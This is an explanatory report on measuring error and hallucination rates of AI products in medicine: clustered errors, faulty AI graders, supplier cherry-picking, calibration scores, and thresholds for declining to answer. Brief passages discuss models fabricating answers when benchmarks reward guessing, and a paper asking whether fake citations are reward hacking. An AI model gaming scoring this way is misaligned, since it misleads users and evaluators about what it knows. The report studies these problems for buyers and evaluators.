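The 0.05 is only an illustration, and real clustering can be stronger. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial note-drafting products on the same 142 consultations, which gave 565 notes. An AI model proposed candidate errors, of which 5,898 seemed important enough to check. A panel of that model and one from another developer, with a third model to break ties, confirmed 618 of them, or 10.5%. Treating the candidates as independent gives an interval of 9.7% to 11.3%. Allowing for clustering gives 8.9% to 12.1%, which is twice as wide. That implies a design effect of about 4, so the 5,898 candidates gave about as much information as 1,400 independent ones.

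Clustering matters much less when the unit is the whole note. Fox and colleagues found at least one confirmed failure in 31.3% of notes, with an interval of 27.0% to 35.6%. If they had ignored that several notes came from each consultation, the interval would have been about 27.5% to 35.1%.

Counting whole notes is also safer when a test finds no errors, because there are then no errors to show how they cluster. Suppose 100 notes with 3,000 sentences have no errors. By the rule of three, the error rate seems to be below 1 in 1,000 sentences, but a correlation of 0.05 between sentences in the same note would raise that limit to about 1 in 400. The limit per note is 3 in 100 whatever the correlation.

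When a test does find errors, an analyst can use a cluster bootstrap instead of guessing the correlation. The analyst draws whole notes at random from the test, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then recalculates the error rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated rates is the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers, resamples 82 papers 10,000 times.

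### Graders that make mistakes

Testing more cases makes a measured error rate more precise, but it doesn't correct grading mistakes. If 100 of 10,000 sentences (1%) are wrong, a grader that catches 80% of errors but also flags 3% of correct sentences will flag 80 of the wrong sentences and 297 of the 9,900 correct ones. The reported error rate will be 377 in 10,000, or about 3.8%, and nearly four in five flags will be false.

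Such a grader is poor at telling good products from better ones. Halving the true error rate from 1% to 0.5% only lowers the reported rate from 3.8% to 3.4%. Above a true rate of 13%, the reported rate is too low, because the grader misses more errors than the number of correct answers it wrongly flags.

If the grader's own error rates are known, simple algebra can undo the distortion. *Sensitivity* is the share of real errors that the grader flags (here 0.80), and *specificity* is the share of sound items that it passes (here 0.97). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the two sources of flags:

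reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.0377 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0077 ÷ 0.77 = 1%, which is correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using the formula for AI graders and estimating their sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of items that people have also marked.

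The correction works well for common errors and badly for rare ones. If the grader's false-flag rate were 2% instead of 3%, the same reported 3.8% would correct to a true rate of 2.3%. If it were 4%, the corrected rate would be negative. At a true rate of 1%, a small error in the false-flag rate changes the corrected rate 99 times as much as an equal error in the sensitivity. The calibration set in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* had 94 negative items, and the AI grader wrongly flagged 3 of them. The exact interval for that false-flag rate runs from about 0.7% to 9%. That may be precise enough for the study's own question of how often different reviewers make similar points, but it is far too wide for measuring a 1% hallucination rate.

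A larger calibration set helps, but it may require so much human marking that the grader adds nothing. To estimate a 3% false-flag rate to within half a percentage point, people would have to mark about 4,500 sound sentences. If they instead marked 4,500 random sentences and counted the errors, they could estimate a 1% hallucination rate to within 0.3 percentage points without a grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also points out that if the grader is barely better than chance, the denominator is close to zero and the corrected rate becomes unstable.

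The formula also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate on the calibration set as on everything else. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* calls its own version of this assumption "plausible but untested". A buyer should doubt this assumption more when a supplier calibrated its grader on an older model's notes, because newer models may make subtler errors.

People could also review everything the grader flags, as Pieces described doing, plus a random sample of what it passed. In the example above, doctors would read the 377 flagged sentences and confirm 80 errors. Suppose they also read 1,000 of the 9,623 unflagged sentences and find 2 more errors. The exact interval for 2 in 1,000 corresponds to between about 2 and 70 errors in the unflagged group, so the total error rate lies between 0.8% and 1.5%. Reading 1,377 sentences chosen entirely at random would have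 given an interval of about 0.6% to 1.7%.

### How good current graders are

Fox and colleagues measured how much an AI grader's setup affects the count. They re-reviewed about a fifth of the notes under a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, keeping the model and evidence the same. The share of candidate errors that the panel confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Under the same strict instruction, models from two different families found errors in 27.8% and 54.8% of notes.

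Using several graders is a popular remedy, and *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* reports that a jury of AI models can replicate physicians' fact-checking. In Fox and colleagues' audit, though, adding a second model and a tiebreaker to the stricter model changed the share of notes flagged by only one percentage point. Combining graders can average out random mistakes, but not mistakes that come from a standard they all share.

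Two clinicians then checked samples of the audit's output. They upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed errors they saw, so the panel raised few false alarms. But they also judged all 13 rejected candidates in those samples to be real failures. Those 13 came from candidates the panel had rated as important, so they cannot be used to estimate a miss rate for the whole audit. They do suggest that the audit's count of one note in three is more likely too low than too high, at least by those clinicians' standard.

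Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) built VeriFact at Stanford to check summaries of hospital stays against patients' records. It may be the best-documented AI grader for clinical text. VeriFact splits a summary into statements and searches the record for up to 50 relevant facts per statement. A language model then marks each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed. To test it, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labeling 13,290 statements about 100 patients, with three clinicians on each statement. A majority vote, plus discussion of the hardest cases, settled the final label.

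VeriFact agreed with these final labels on up to 92.7% of statements, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. The figure for VeriFact in the version published later in *NEJM AI* was 93.2%, according to HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026). Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact may check facts better than the average clinician.

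That comparison mixes units, since VeriFact's 92.7% is for whole sentences and the clinicians' 88.5% is for atomic claims. VeriFact is well ahead on sentences, where clinicians agreed with one another 84.7% of the time, and level on atomic claims, where it scored 88.8%.

The second problem is that VeriFact's score measures agreement with a consensus, while the clinicians' scores measure agreement with one another. Two people who make occasional mistakes disagree whenever only one of them is wrong, so each is right more often than they agree. If two clinicians err independently on a yes-or-no judgement and agree 88.5% of the time, each is right about 94% of the time. The same calculation for sentences gives about 92%. By this rough estimate, VeriFact is about as good as a typical clinician on sentences and somewhat worse on atomic claims. That is still impressive for a system that uses free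 models and is not subject to fatigue, and it makes checking every summary affordable.

Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how well a grader catches errors. If 90% of statements are supported, a grader that approved everything would score 90%. In Chung and colleagues' data, even the human labels seem unreliable for unsupported statements. Agreement was between 31% and 34% on statements that at least one of the three clinicians had marked as not supported. Agreement would be about that level if the three always split two to one, so all three rarely agreed that a statement was unsupported. A buyer should therefore ask for a grader's sensitivity and specificity, and ask how many people marked each item in the calibration set.

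Like most graders of this type, VeriFact cannot detect omissions and treats the patient's record as true even where it is wrong. It also did worse on summaries written by people, which often contained information missing from the available record. Chung and colleagues warn that its agreement on atomic claims could fall from 88.8% toward 79% once clinicians edit the AI's drafts.

### Correcting a large machine-marked sample with a small human one

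Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the accuracy of human marking with the scale of machine marking. It starts from the human rate and uses the machine's marks only to correct for an unlucky sample:

estimate = human rate in small sample + w × (machine rate in large sample − machine rate in small sample)

The weight w is usually between 0 and 1, and a later version called PPI++ sets w to make the interval as narrow as possible.

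Suppose the grader from the earlier example checks a million sentences and flags 3.8% of them. Doctors check a random 2,000 of these and find errors in 1.2%. The grader flagged 4.2% of the same 2,000. The sample has a higher share of flagged sentences than the full million, so it probably has a higher share of errors too. The best weight for this grader is about 0.2, so the estimate becomes 1.2% + 0.2 × (3.8% − 4.2%) = 1.12%.

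The grader's false flags appear in both machine rates and, on average, cancel out. The method therefore needs no separate estimates of the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and a bad grader widens the interval but does not bias the estimate. The method does require that the doctors mark a random sample and mark it correctly.

How much human marking the method saves depends on the grader. With the grader above, 2,000 human-marked sentences become as informative as about 2,400, which is hardly worth the trouble. A grader that caught 90% of errors and wrongly flagged only 0.2% of sound sentences would make them as informative as about 7,500. When errors are rare, developers should first reduce false flags.

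The human-marked outputs also have to come from the product under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that a calibration set for the Rogan–Gladen formula can in principle serve for several models, if the grader behaves the same way on all of them. PPI++ needs new human marks for each model, so a hospital comparing five products would have to pay for five samples, but it would not have to assume that the grader behaves the same way on all five.

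### Choosing what to report

This arithmetic does not protect a buyer from a supplier that selects, deliberately or not, what goes into the rate. The choice of cases alone can change the rate substantially. In Fox and colleagues' audit, the same three products had at least one confirmed failure in 43% of notes from recorded British primary-care consultations, 28% from American ones, and 17% from scenarios the researchers wrote. A supplier could build a test from any of these and describe it as "realistic consultations".

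Excluding cases after seeing the results is especially risky when errors are rare. If a test of 10,000 notes finds 10 errors, and the supplier then drops five notes because of "poor audio", the measured error rate could halve. The exclusions may be reasonable, but someone should have written the rule for them before seeing the results.

Trying many prompts and reporting only the best one also lowers the reported error rate. Suppose a supplier tests 20 prompts on 300 cases each, and all of them have a true error rate of 1%. Each prompt has a 5% chance of making no errors, so there is a 63% chance that at least one will make none. The supplier could then apply the rule of three to that prompt and report a rate below 1%. With larger tests the effect is smaller but still substantial. If ten equally good prompts each have 10 expected errors in 1,000 cases, the best of them will typically make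 five or six errors. Picking the best prompt is good engineering, but the supplier needs to test that prompt again on new cases and report the second result.

Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) asked each of the 1,500 custom medical chatbots in *Do No Harm?* the same question five times. Averaging over all five answers is fair. Counting a question as correct if any of the five was right is fair only if users will also get five answers and some way to recognize the best. By that count, a model that is wrong 20% of the time, independently on each attempt, would appear to be wrong on only 0.03% of questions.

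Repeated runs don't replace new cases. Five answers to each of 200 questions make 1,000 answers. If the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.6, the design effect is 3.4, which reduces the effective sample size to fewer than 300 independent answers.

A supplier can rule out most of these problems by fixing the cases, the prompt, the number of runs and the grounds for exclusion before the test starts, and then reporting every run. Buyers can ask for the dated plan and a list of anything the supplier excluded. Fox and colleagues provide such a list for the seven notes they excluded.

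## Reading a calibration score

An error rate describes a system's answers as a whole, but a doctor or lawyer needs to know how far to trust a particular answer. Many systems can attach a confidence figure to each answer. But a system can have a perfect calibration score even if its confidence figures don't help users choose which answers to check.

### Two scores and a diagram

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), an evaluator sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten groups, and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

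ECE = sum over all groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a system gives 80% confidence to half of its answers and gets 70% of those right, and gives 60% confidence to the rest and gets 60% right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. A reliability diagram plots the same groups as points, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. Points on the diagonal are perfectly calibrated, and points below it show overconfidence.

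The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average of

(confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A wrong answer contributes 0.81 if the system gave it 90% confidence, and 0.25 if it gave 50%. When all the answers in a group have the same confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

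- *Calibration* is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy.
- *Resolution* is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. It is high when the confidence figures separate reliable answers from unreliable ones.
- *Uncertainty* is overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy), which doesn't depend on the confidence figures at all.

Suppose a system gives 90% confidence to its answer in each of 10,000 cases, and is right in 95% of the 8,000 common cases and 70% of the 2,000 rare ones. That makes 7,600 + 1,400 = 9,000 right answers, or 90%, so the ECE is zero and the reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal. The Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. But 600 of the 1,000 errors are in the rare cases, which have the same 90% confidence as the common ones.

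The table compares this system with two others that give the same answers but different confidence figures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Errors found by checking the 2,000 least confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every case | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 | about 200 (a random pick) |
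| 95% for common, 70% for rare | 0 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 600 |
| 60% for common, 30% for rare | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 600 |

ECE is the same for the top two rows, although staff using the second system would find three times as many errors for the same work. Their Brier scores differ by only 0.01. Any system that is right 90% of the time can get a Brier score of 0.09 just by always giving 90% confidence. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a scaled version, 1 − Brier score ÷ uncertainty, which is 0% for the top row and 11% for the second.

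The bottom row has terrible calibration, but it is as useful as the second row for deciding which answers to check. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) argues that AUROC is less useful for deployment than calibration because AUROC ignores what the confidence numbers mean. The ranking of answers by confidence probably matters more to a buyer who has to decide which ones staff should review. A hospital can use local data to correct a misleading confidence scale, but not to recover a ranking that the confidence figures never contained.

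A flat 90% does have some value. The hospital can use it to expect about 1,000 wrong answers in 10,000 cases, which is enough to compare the system with staff who make 500 or 2,000 errors in the same number of cases.

### Groups, chance and a common misreading

The evaluator's choice of groups can change the result. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted reliability diagrams for rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, and found that the diagrams differed drastically with nine, ten and eleven groups. Their method forms the groups automatically instead. It starts with each forecast in its own group and merges neighboring groups until the observed frequency never falls as the forecast rises.

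Small tests also tend to make calibration look worse than it is. Chance pushes each group's accuracy above or below its confidence, and ECE counts both gaps as error. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models 100 multiple-choice questions in each of 20 medical specialties. Average ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. A perfectly calibrated model that gets 88 of 100 answers right will score about 0.045 on average if its answers fall evenly into three confidence groups. Much of the error for skin could therefore be due to chance, while the overconfidence in social and preventive medicine is probably real.

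Boie and colleagues also mistakenly interpret an ECE of 0.10 as a rate of at least one "confidently wrong" recommendation in ten. A system that gives 85% confidence and is right 95% of the time has an ECE of 0.10, but only one in 20 of its answers is wrong. The flat 90% system has an ECE of zero, and one in ten of its answers is confidently wrong.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

Developers can calculate confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens it writes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the answer's exact wording. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59 and ten give 0.35, so developers often take a geometric average to avoid penalizing long answers. The result measures how strongly the model's probabilities favor one wording. This works well in a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a single letter. In free text, a model that almost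 always answers Paris may spread its probability over "Paris", "It's Paris" and many longer sentences.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage is simpler, but the number is itself generated text and depends on the model's training and the wording of the question. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, a study of answers to patients' questions about scans, Grok rated its confidence 10 out of 10 for 69% of its answers. The correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.124 or lower for every model. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) found that adding warnings about uncertainty to medical questions did not meaningfully lower the models' stated confidence.

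Developers can also estimate confidence by asking a model the same question many times, grouping the replies by meaning, and taking the share in the largest group. If 40 of 50 replies recommend metformin, the confidence is 80%. This measures consistency, and the MIT Jameel Clinic points out that a model can be consistently wrong. The method also costs far more to run than asking once.

No method of estimating a model's confidence is best everywhere. On 2,487 US medical exam questions, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found better Brier scores with token probabilities than with stated confidence for every model tested. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the scores were only slightly different, at 0.09 and 0.10, and calibration error was below 0.10 with both methods. But in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty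 and Consistency* (2026), GPT-4o's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.20 and 0.40 on three sets of claims, and token-based confidence did no better. A calibration score therefore describes one model, one source of confidence and one task, and a seller who quotes it should name all three.

Buyers can rarely find even a general calibration score for the underlying model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included calibration results.

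### One figure for a long document

A discharge summary contains dozens of claims, and a single confidence figure can't show which of them are wrong. It is also unclear whether the figure describes the average claim or the whole document. If each of 30 claims independently has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98^30, or about 55%. A product could display either 98% or 55%, and both would be calibrated.

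Separate confidence figures for each claim would help, but they are harder to produce because training data usually show only whether the final answer was right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to give a confidence for each step of a mathematical solution. The researchers first multiplied these figures to get a confidence for the whole solution. Ten steps at 80% each then give 11%, which is sensible if the solution is wrong. But the model could reach that figure without identifying the bad step, and 80% per step is too high if several steps are wrong. Using the lowest step's figure for the whole solution instead rewards the model for finding the weakest step, and it reduced the calibration error for individual steps from 0.311 to 0.258.

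Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a much lower error of 0.130 on the same measure. Wu and colleagues attribute this to its higher accuracy (89% of its steps were right) rather than to better confidence estimates. The small model ranked steps better, with an AUROC of 0.79 against Gemini's 0.72. A buyer choosing software to highlight doubtful sentences would need to see the AUROC comparison.

### Does calibration make errors unavoidable?

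The theorem by Kalai and colleagues that ties a model's errors in generating statements to its errors in sorting them also involves calibration, and it is easy to take it to mean that a well-calibrated product has to hallucinate. The theorem applies to pretrained models, before any later training, and it uses a different kind of calibration from the one that ECE measures:

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

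Birthdays have two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is only about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. For the set of statements to which the model gives more than a certain probability, δ is the difference between their share of the model's output and their share of the training text.

If a model misclassifies 15% of birthday statements, its error rate and its calibration error, δ, must add up to at least 0.29, so it can avoid errors only if δ is large. But pretraining keeps δ small. If the model generated those statements too often, scaling down all their probabilities would fit the training text better, and pretraining finds adjustments that simple.

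An earlier version of the result appeared in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The bound based on facts that appear only once in the training text works because, as Alan Turing showed, the share of such facts estimates how often the next fact would be new. Its correction for the number of training examples is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion, so the bound is informative only for very large training sets, such as those used for language models.

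A buyer can have both calibration and accuracy. A system that answers only from a verified database has a large δ because its output looks nothing like ordinary training text. But if it assigns 100% confidence to each answer and every answer is right, its ECE is zero.

Training after pretraining often damages calibration. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and much worse calibrated after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 650 experiments that measured confidence by agreement across 50 replies. Pretrained models, even small ones, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Many models with later training were overconfident.

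Of three versions of one model, the pretrained version and the one trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than the one trained on people's preferences between answers. This is probably because pretraining and imitation both penalize a model for giving the wrong probabilities, while preference training doesn't.

Letting a pretrained model reason step by step before answering mathematics problems made it underconfident. The method measures confidence as the share of replies that agree, so 30 matching replies out of 50 give 60% confidence, but the most common answer was almost always right. A supplier that switches on a reasoning mode should therefore measure calibration again, even if accuracy has improved.

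### Training with calibration rewards

Developers can reward calibration directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write an answer and a confidence *q*, and used this reward:

reward = outcome − (*q* − outcome)²

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% earns −0.01. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the model does best by stating confidence *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This increases with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty, by contrast, can favor a deliberately wrong answer. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn zero.

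MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, an April 2026 announcement from the researchers' own university, reports that their method reduced calibration error by up to 90% while maintaining or improving accuracy, both on the tasks used in training and on new ones. The 90% figure matches only the results on the type of question used in training. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. On such questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the same model trained only to answer correctly, a reduction of 92%. Their accuracy was 62.1% and 63.0%, respectively. On six datasets not used in training, ECE was 0.21 instead of 0.46, a reduction of about half. None of these tests used patient records or legal files.

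The comparison model was also easy to beat. It was right 63% of the time, and its ECE of 0.37 and AUROC of 0.50 are what it would score if it gave every answer about 100% confidence. Training a separate program to predict whether its answers were right reduced the ECE to 0.07 on the familiar task and 0.24 on the unfamiliar ones, close to the new method's results. The new method had a clearer advantage in ranking answers on unfamiliar tasks, where its AUROC was 0.68 compared with 0.58, and that advantage matters more to a buyer than the 90% figure.

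Other researchers have also found that calibration is worse on new tasks. Wu and colleagues trained their model on mathematics and reduced its calibration error on competition problems from 0.330 to 0.032. On SimpleQA, the benchmark of short factual questions, the error fell only from 0.821 to 0.459. The model got 5.8% of those questions right, so its confidence was still far too high. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), a model trained on trivia with a similar reward had an ECE of about 0.16 on trivia and 0.33 on school mathematics, which was new to it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) used a different training method and reports errors of about 0.10 on familiar tasks and 0.18 on new ones.

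Halving calibration error with little or no loss of accuracy is still useful. Developers can also influence when a model declines to answer by changing how they score its refusals.

### When the cases change

Calibration depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a hospital buys the flat 90% system, and rare cases make up half of its work instead of a fifth. Overall accuracy falls to 82.5% and the ECE rises from zero to 0.075, although the software is unchanged. The system that gave 95% and 70% would still have an ECE of zero, because its figures distinguish the two kinds of case.

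A change in a disease's prevalence has a similar effect. Suppose a tool was developed in a population where 20% of patients have a disease, and it gives one patient a 50% chance of having it. The odds before any findings were 1 to 4, and the tool raised them to 1 to 1, so the patient's findings multiplied the odds by four. In a clinic where only 2% of patients have the disease, the same findings would multiply odds of 1 to 49 by four, giving 4 to 49. That is a probability of about 8%, but the tool would still display 50%. This calculation assumes that the disease looks the same in both places, which it may not if the clinic sees earlier or milder cases.

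Van Calster and colleagues give a real example from ADNEX, a conventional statistical model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Researchers built it with data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and tested it on 894 recruited between 2015 and 2019. It still ranked tumors by risk well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted.

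A hospital can often repair this kind of error by recalibrating on local cases with known outcomes. A common method converts each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), and fits two numbers:

corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

The number *a* moves all the estimates up or down, and *b* makes them more or less extreme. For ADNEX, keeping *b* at 1 gives an *a* of 0.81, which turns an estimate of 10% into 20%. Doctors often use 10% as the threshold for more extensive surgery, so a correction of that size could change treatment.

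Recalibration needs local data. Staff have to check around 400 answers that the model gave with 90% confidence to measure their accuracy to within about 3 percentage points, and they need additional answers for each other confidence level. They should then test the corrected figures on new cases. The correction can become inaccurate after a model update or a change in the patient mix.

This method can't improve the ranking, because it keeps the cases in the same order. In the hospital with many rare cases, it would change the system's flat 90% to a flat 82.5%. If staff can identify the rare cases themselves, for example from a diagnosis code, they can recalibrate each group separately and get 95% for common cases and 70% for rare ones. That improvement comes from the hospital's knowledge of its patients rather than the model's confidence.

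### What a good score certifies

A low ECE from a large test certifies that, on cases like those tested, answers with about 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time. This may not hold for a particular disease or group of patients. Van Calster and colleagues call calibration "strong" if it holds for every combination of patient characteristics, which they consider practically unachievable. They suggest separate calibration plots for important subgroups instead. A seller should be able to supply these plots, with the AUROC and the number of answers behind each point. A model with a low ECE can also give its most dangerous wrong answers with high confidence.

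Good calibration does not establish that a system is worth using, even when its ranking is also good. That depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. With ADNEX, a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessarily extensive operations for each cancer treated. Doctors from different countries chose thresholds from 5% to 40%, and at 40% the limit is three such operations for every two cancers. A patient with a calibrated risk estimate of 20% would be sent for extensive surgery at the 10% threshold but not at the 40% threshold.

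## Choosing when the system should decline or hand over

A system with a confidence threshold answers when its confidence score is above the threshold, and otherwise declines or passes the case to a person. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and on what happens to the cases the system doesn't answer.

### The break-even rule

Give a correct answer 1 point, declining 0, and a wrong answer a penalty of L points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

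*p* − (1 − *p*) × L

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). To make a chosen threshold *t* the break-even point, set L = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*). A wrong answer then costs 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which would put the break-even point at 67%.

A buyer will usually set the penalty first and work out the threshold from it. If a pharmacist thinks that one wrong dose cancels the benefit of 19 right ones, the penalty L is 19 and the threshold is 19 ÷ 20, or 95%. The same product might need a threshold of only 50% for questions about visiting hours.

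The rule assumes that there is no penalty for declining. If each referral deducts *r* points for staff time or delay, the system should answer when its confidence is above (L − *r*) ÷ (L + 1). With L at 19 and *r* at 1, the threshold falls from 95% to 90%. The rule also assumes that confidence is calibrated and varies between cases. A system that gives every answer 90% confidence will answer everything at a threshold of 85% and nothing at 95%.

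### Grading that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks set L to zero, which makes the break-even point zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that this discourages developers from adopting methods that reduce hallucination. They tested this with a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. On SimpleQA, the safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%. But it also lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

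One proposed remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, as some human exams do, and to add such instructions to mainstream benchmarks. A model can then guess when there is no penalty and decline to answer when there is one. When the instructions told GPT-5 to make its best guess, the safeguard no longer reduced accuracy.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) correctly argues that rewarding abstention cannot show a model when to abstain. But its claim that a model has no way to detect that it lacks grounds for an answer is too strong. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the confidence of Google's Gemma 3 27B closely tracked its error rate, and the model declined more often when confidence was low, although its threshold was low and it kept answering until confidence fell to about 39%. Models also differ widely in how they handle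 questions with no answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models invented species names and allowed them to reply "NA". The share of names for which a model made up an answer ranged from 0.5% to 92%.

It is unclear how much hallucination would fall with better grading. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate them experimentally. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a threshold, so good behavior under stated penalties may not carry over to ordinary use.

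Some benchmarks have started to discourage guessing. Jackson and colleagues cite the argument as their reason for subtracting a point for each wrong answer in AA-Omniscience, and Artificial Analysis added a test of recalling facts without guessing to version 4.0 of its headline index, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. But a one-point penalty still rewards answering whenever the model's chance of being right is above 50%. With a three-point penalty, Claude Fable 5.2's net score of 67 would fall to about 43, and with a nine-point penalty to about −29, below the zero it would get by declining every question. The model might decline more often if told of the higher penalty, but the published score can't show whether it would.

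### Putting the threshold in the prompt

The easiest way to apply a threshold is to write it into the model's instructions. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but all four still scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 without the safeguard.

Stating a confidence threshold in the prompt may have little or no effect on when small models abstain. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The threshold made almost no difference even when the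 prompt stated the probability that a candidate answer was right, so that the model only had to compare two numbers. A seller who shows that a product often says "I don't know" has therefore not shown that it declines the right questions.

Training doesn't necessarily fix this. Wu and colleagues trained a small model with the penalty *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), stating a different threshold for each question. Changing the threshold hardly affected when the model refused, and it declined too much even when told that errors carried no penalty. They had more success training it to state its confidence and applying the threshold afterwards. Keeping the threshold in ordinary software outside the model also guarantees that raising it never makes the system answer more questions.

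### Error against coverage

Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers itself. To see how a confidence threshold affects errors, an evaluator sorts test cases from most to least confident and plots the error rate among answered cases as coverage grows. If confidence ranks the answers well, the error rate stays low while the system answers only the easy cases and rises near full coverage.

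For example, a system might receive 1,000 queries, answer the 700 it is most confident about with a 2% error rate, and pass the other 300 to staff. It would make 14 errors. Whether this arrangement is good depends on the 300 queries passed to staff, which the seller's 2% figure excludes. In the table, we assume that the system would have got 60 of these wrong, and that staff take ten minutes per query and make errors on 5%.

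| Queries answered | System's errors | Error rate of answers | Passed to staff | Passed on needlessly | Staff hours | All errors, staff's included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 74 | 7.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 74 |
| 900 | 39 | 4.3% | 100 | 65 | 17 | 44 |
| 800 | 22 | 2.8% | 200 | 148 | 33 | 32 |
| 700 | 14 | 2.0% | 300 | 240 | 50 | 29 |

A case is referred needlessly if the system's own answer would have been right. At 70% coverage, four in five referrals are needless, and the error rate of the whole service is 2.9%, not 2%. The last 100 referrals take as long as the first 100 but prevent only three errors, compared with 30.

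Referral can also hurt people directly, for example by delaying treatment. If one in ten errors and one in 100 referrals harm a patient, the expected number of patients harmed is 7.4 with no referrals, 5.4 with 100, 5.2 with 200 and 5.9 with 300. The 2% error rate with 300 referrals would look best in an advertisement, but patients would do slightly better with 200 referrals and a 2.8% error rate. With so few errors, a hospital would need a larger test to tell these options apart. It would also need to measure how well staff handle the referred cases, which are probably harder than average.

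A better ranking would reduce the trade-off. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of cases that any system must decline to reach a target error rate:

(error rate when answering everything − target) ÷ (1 − target)

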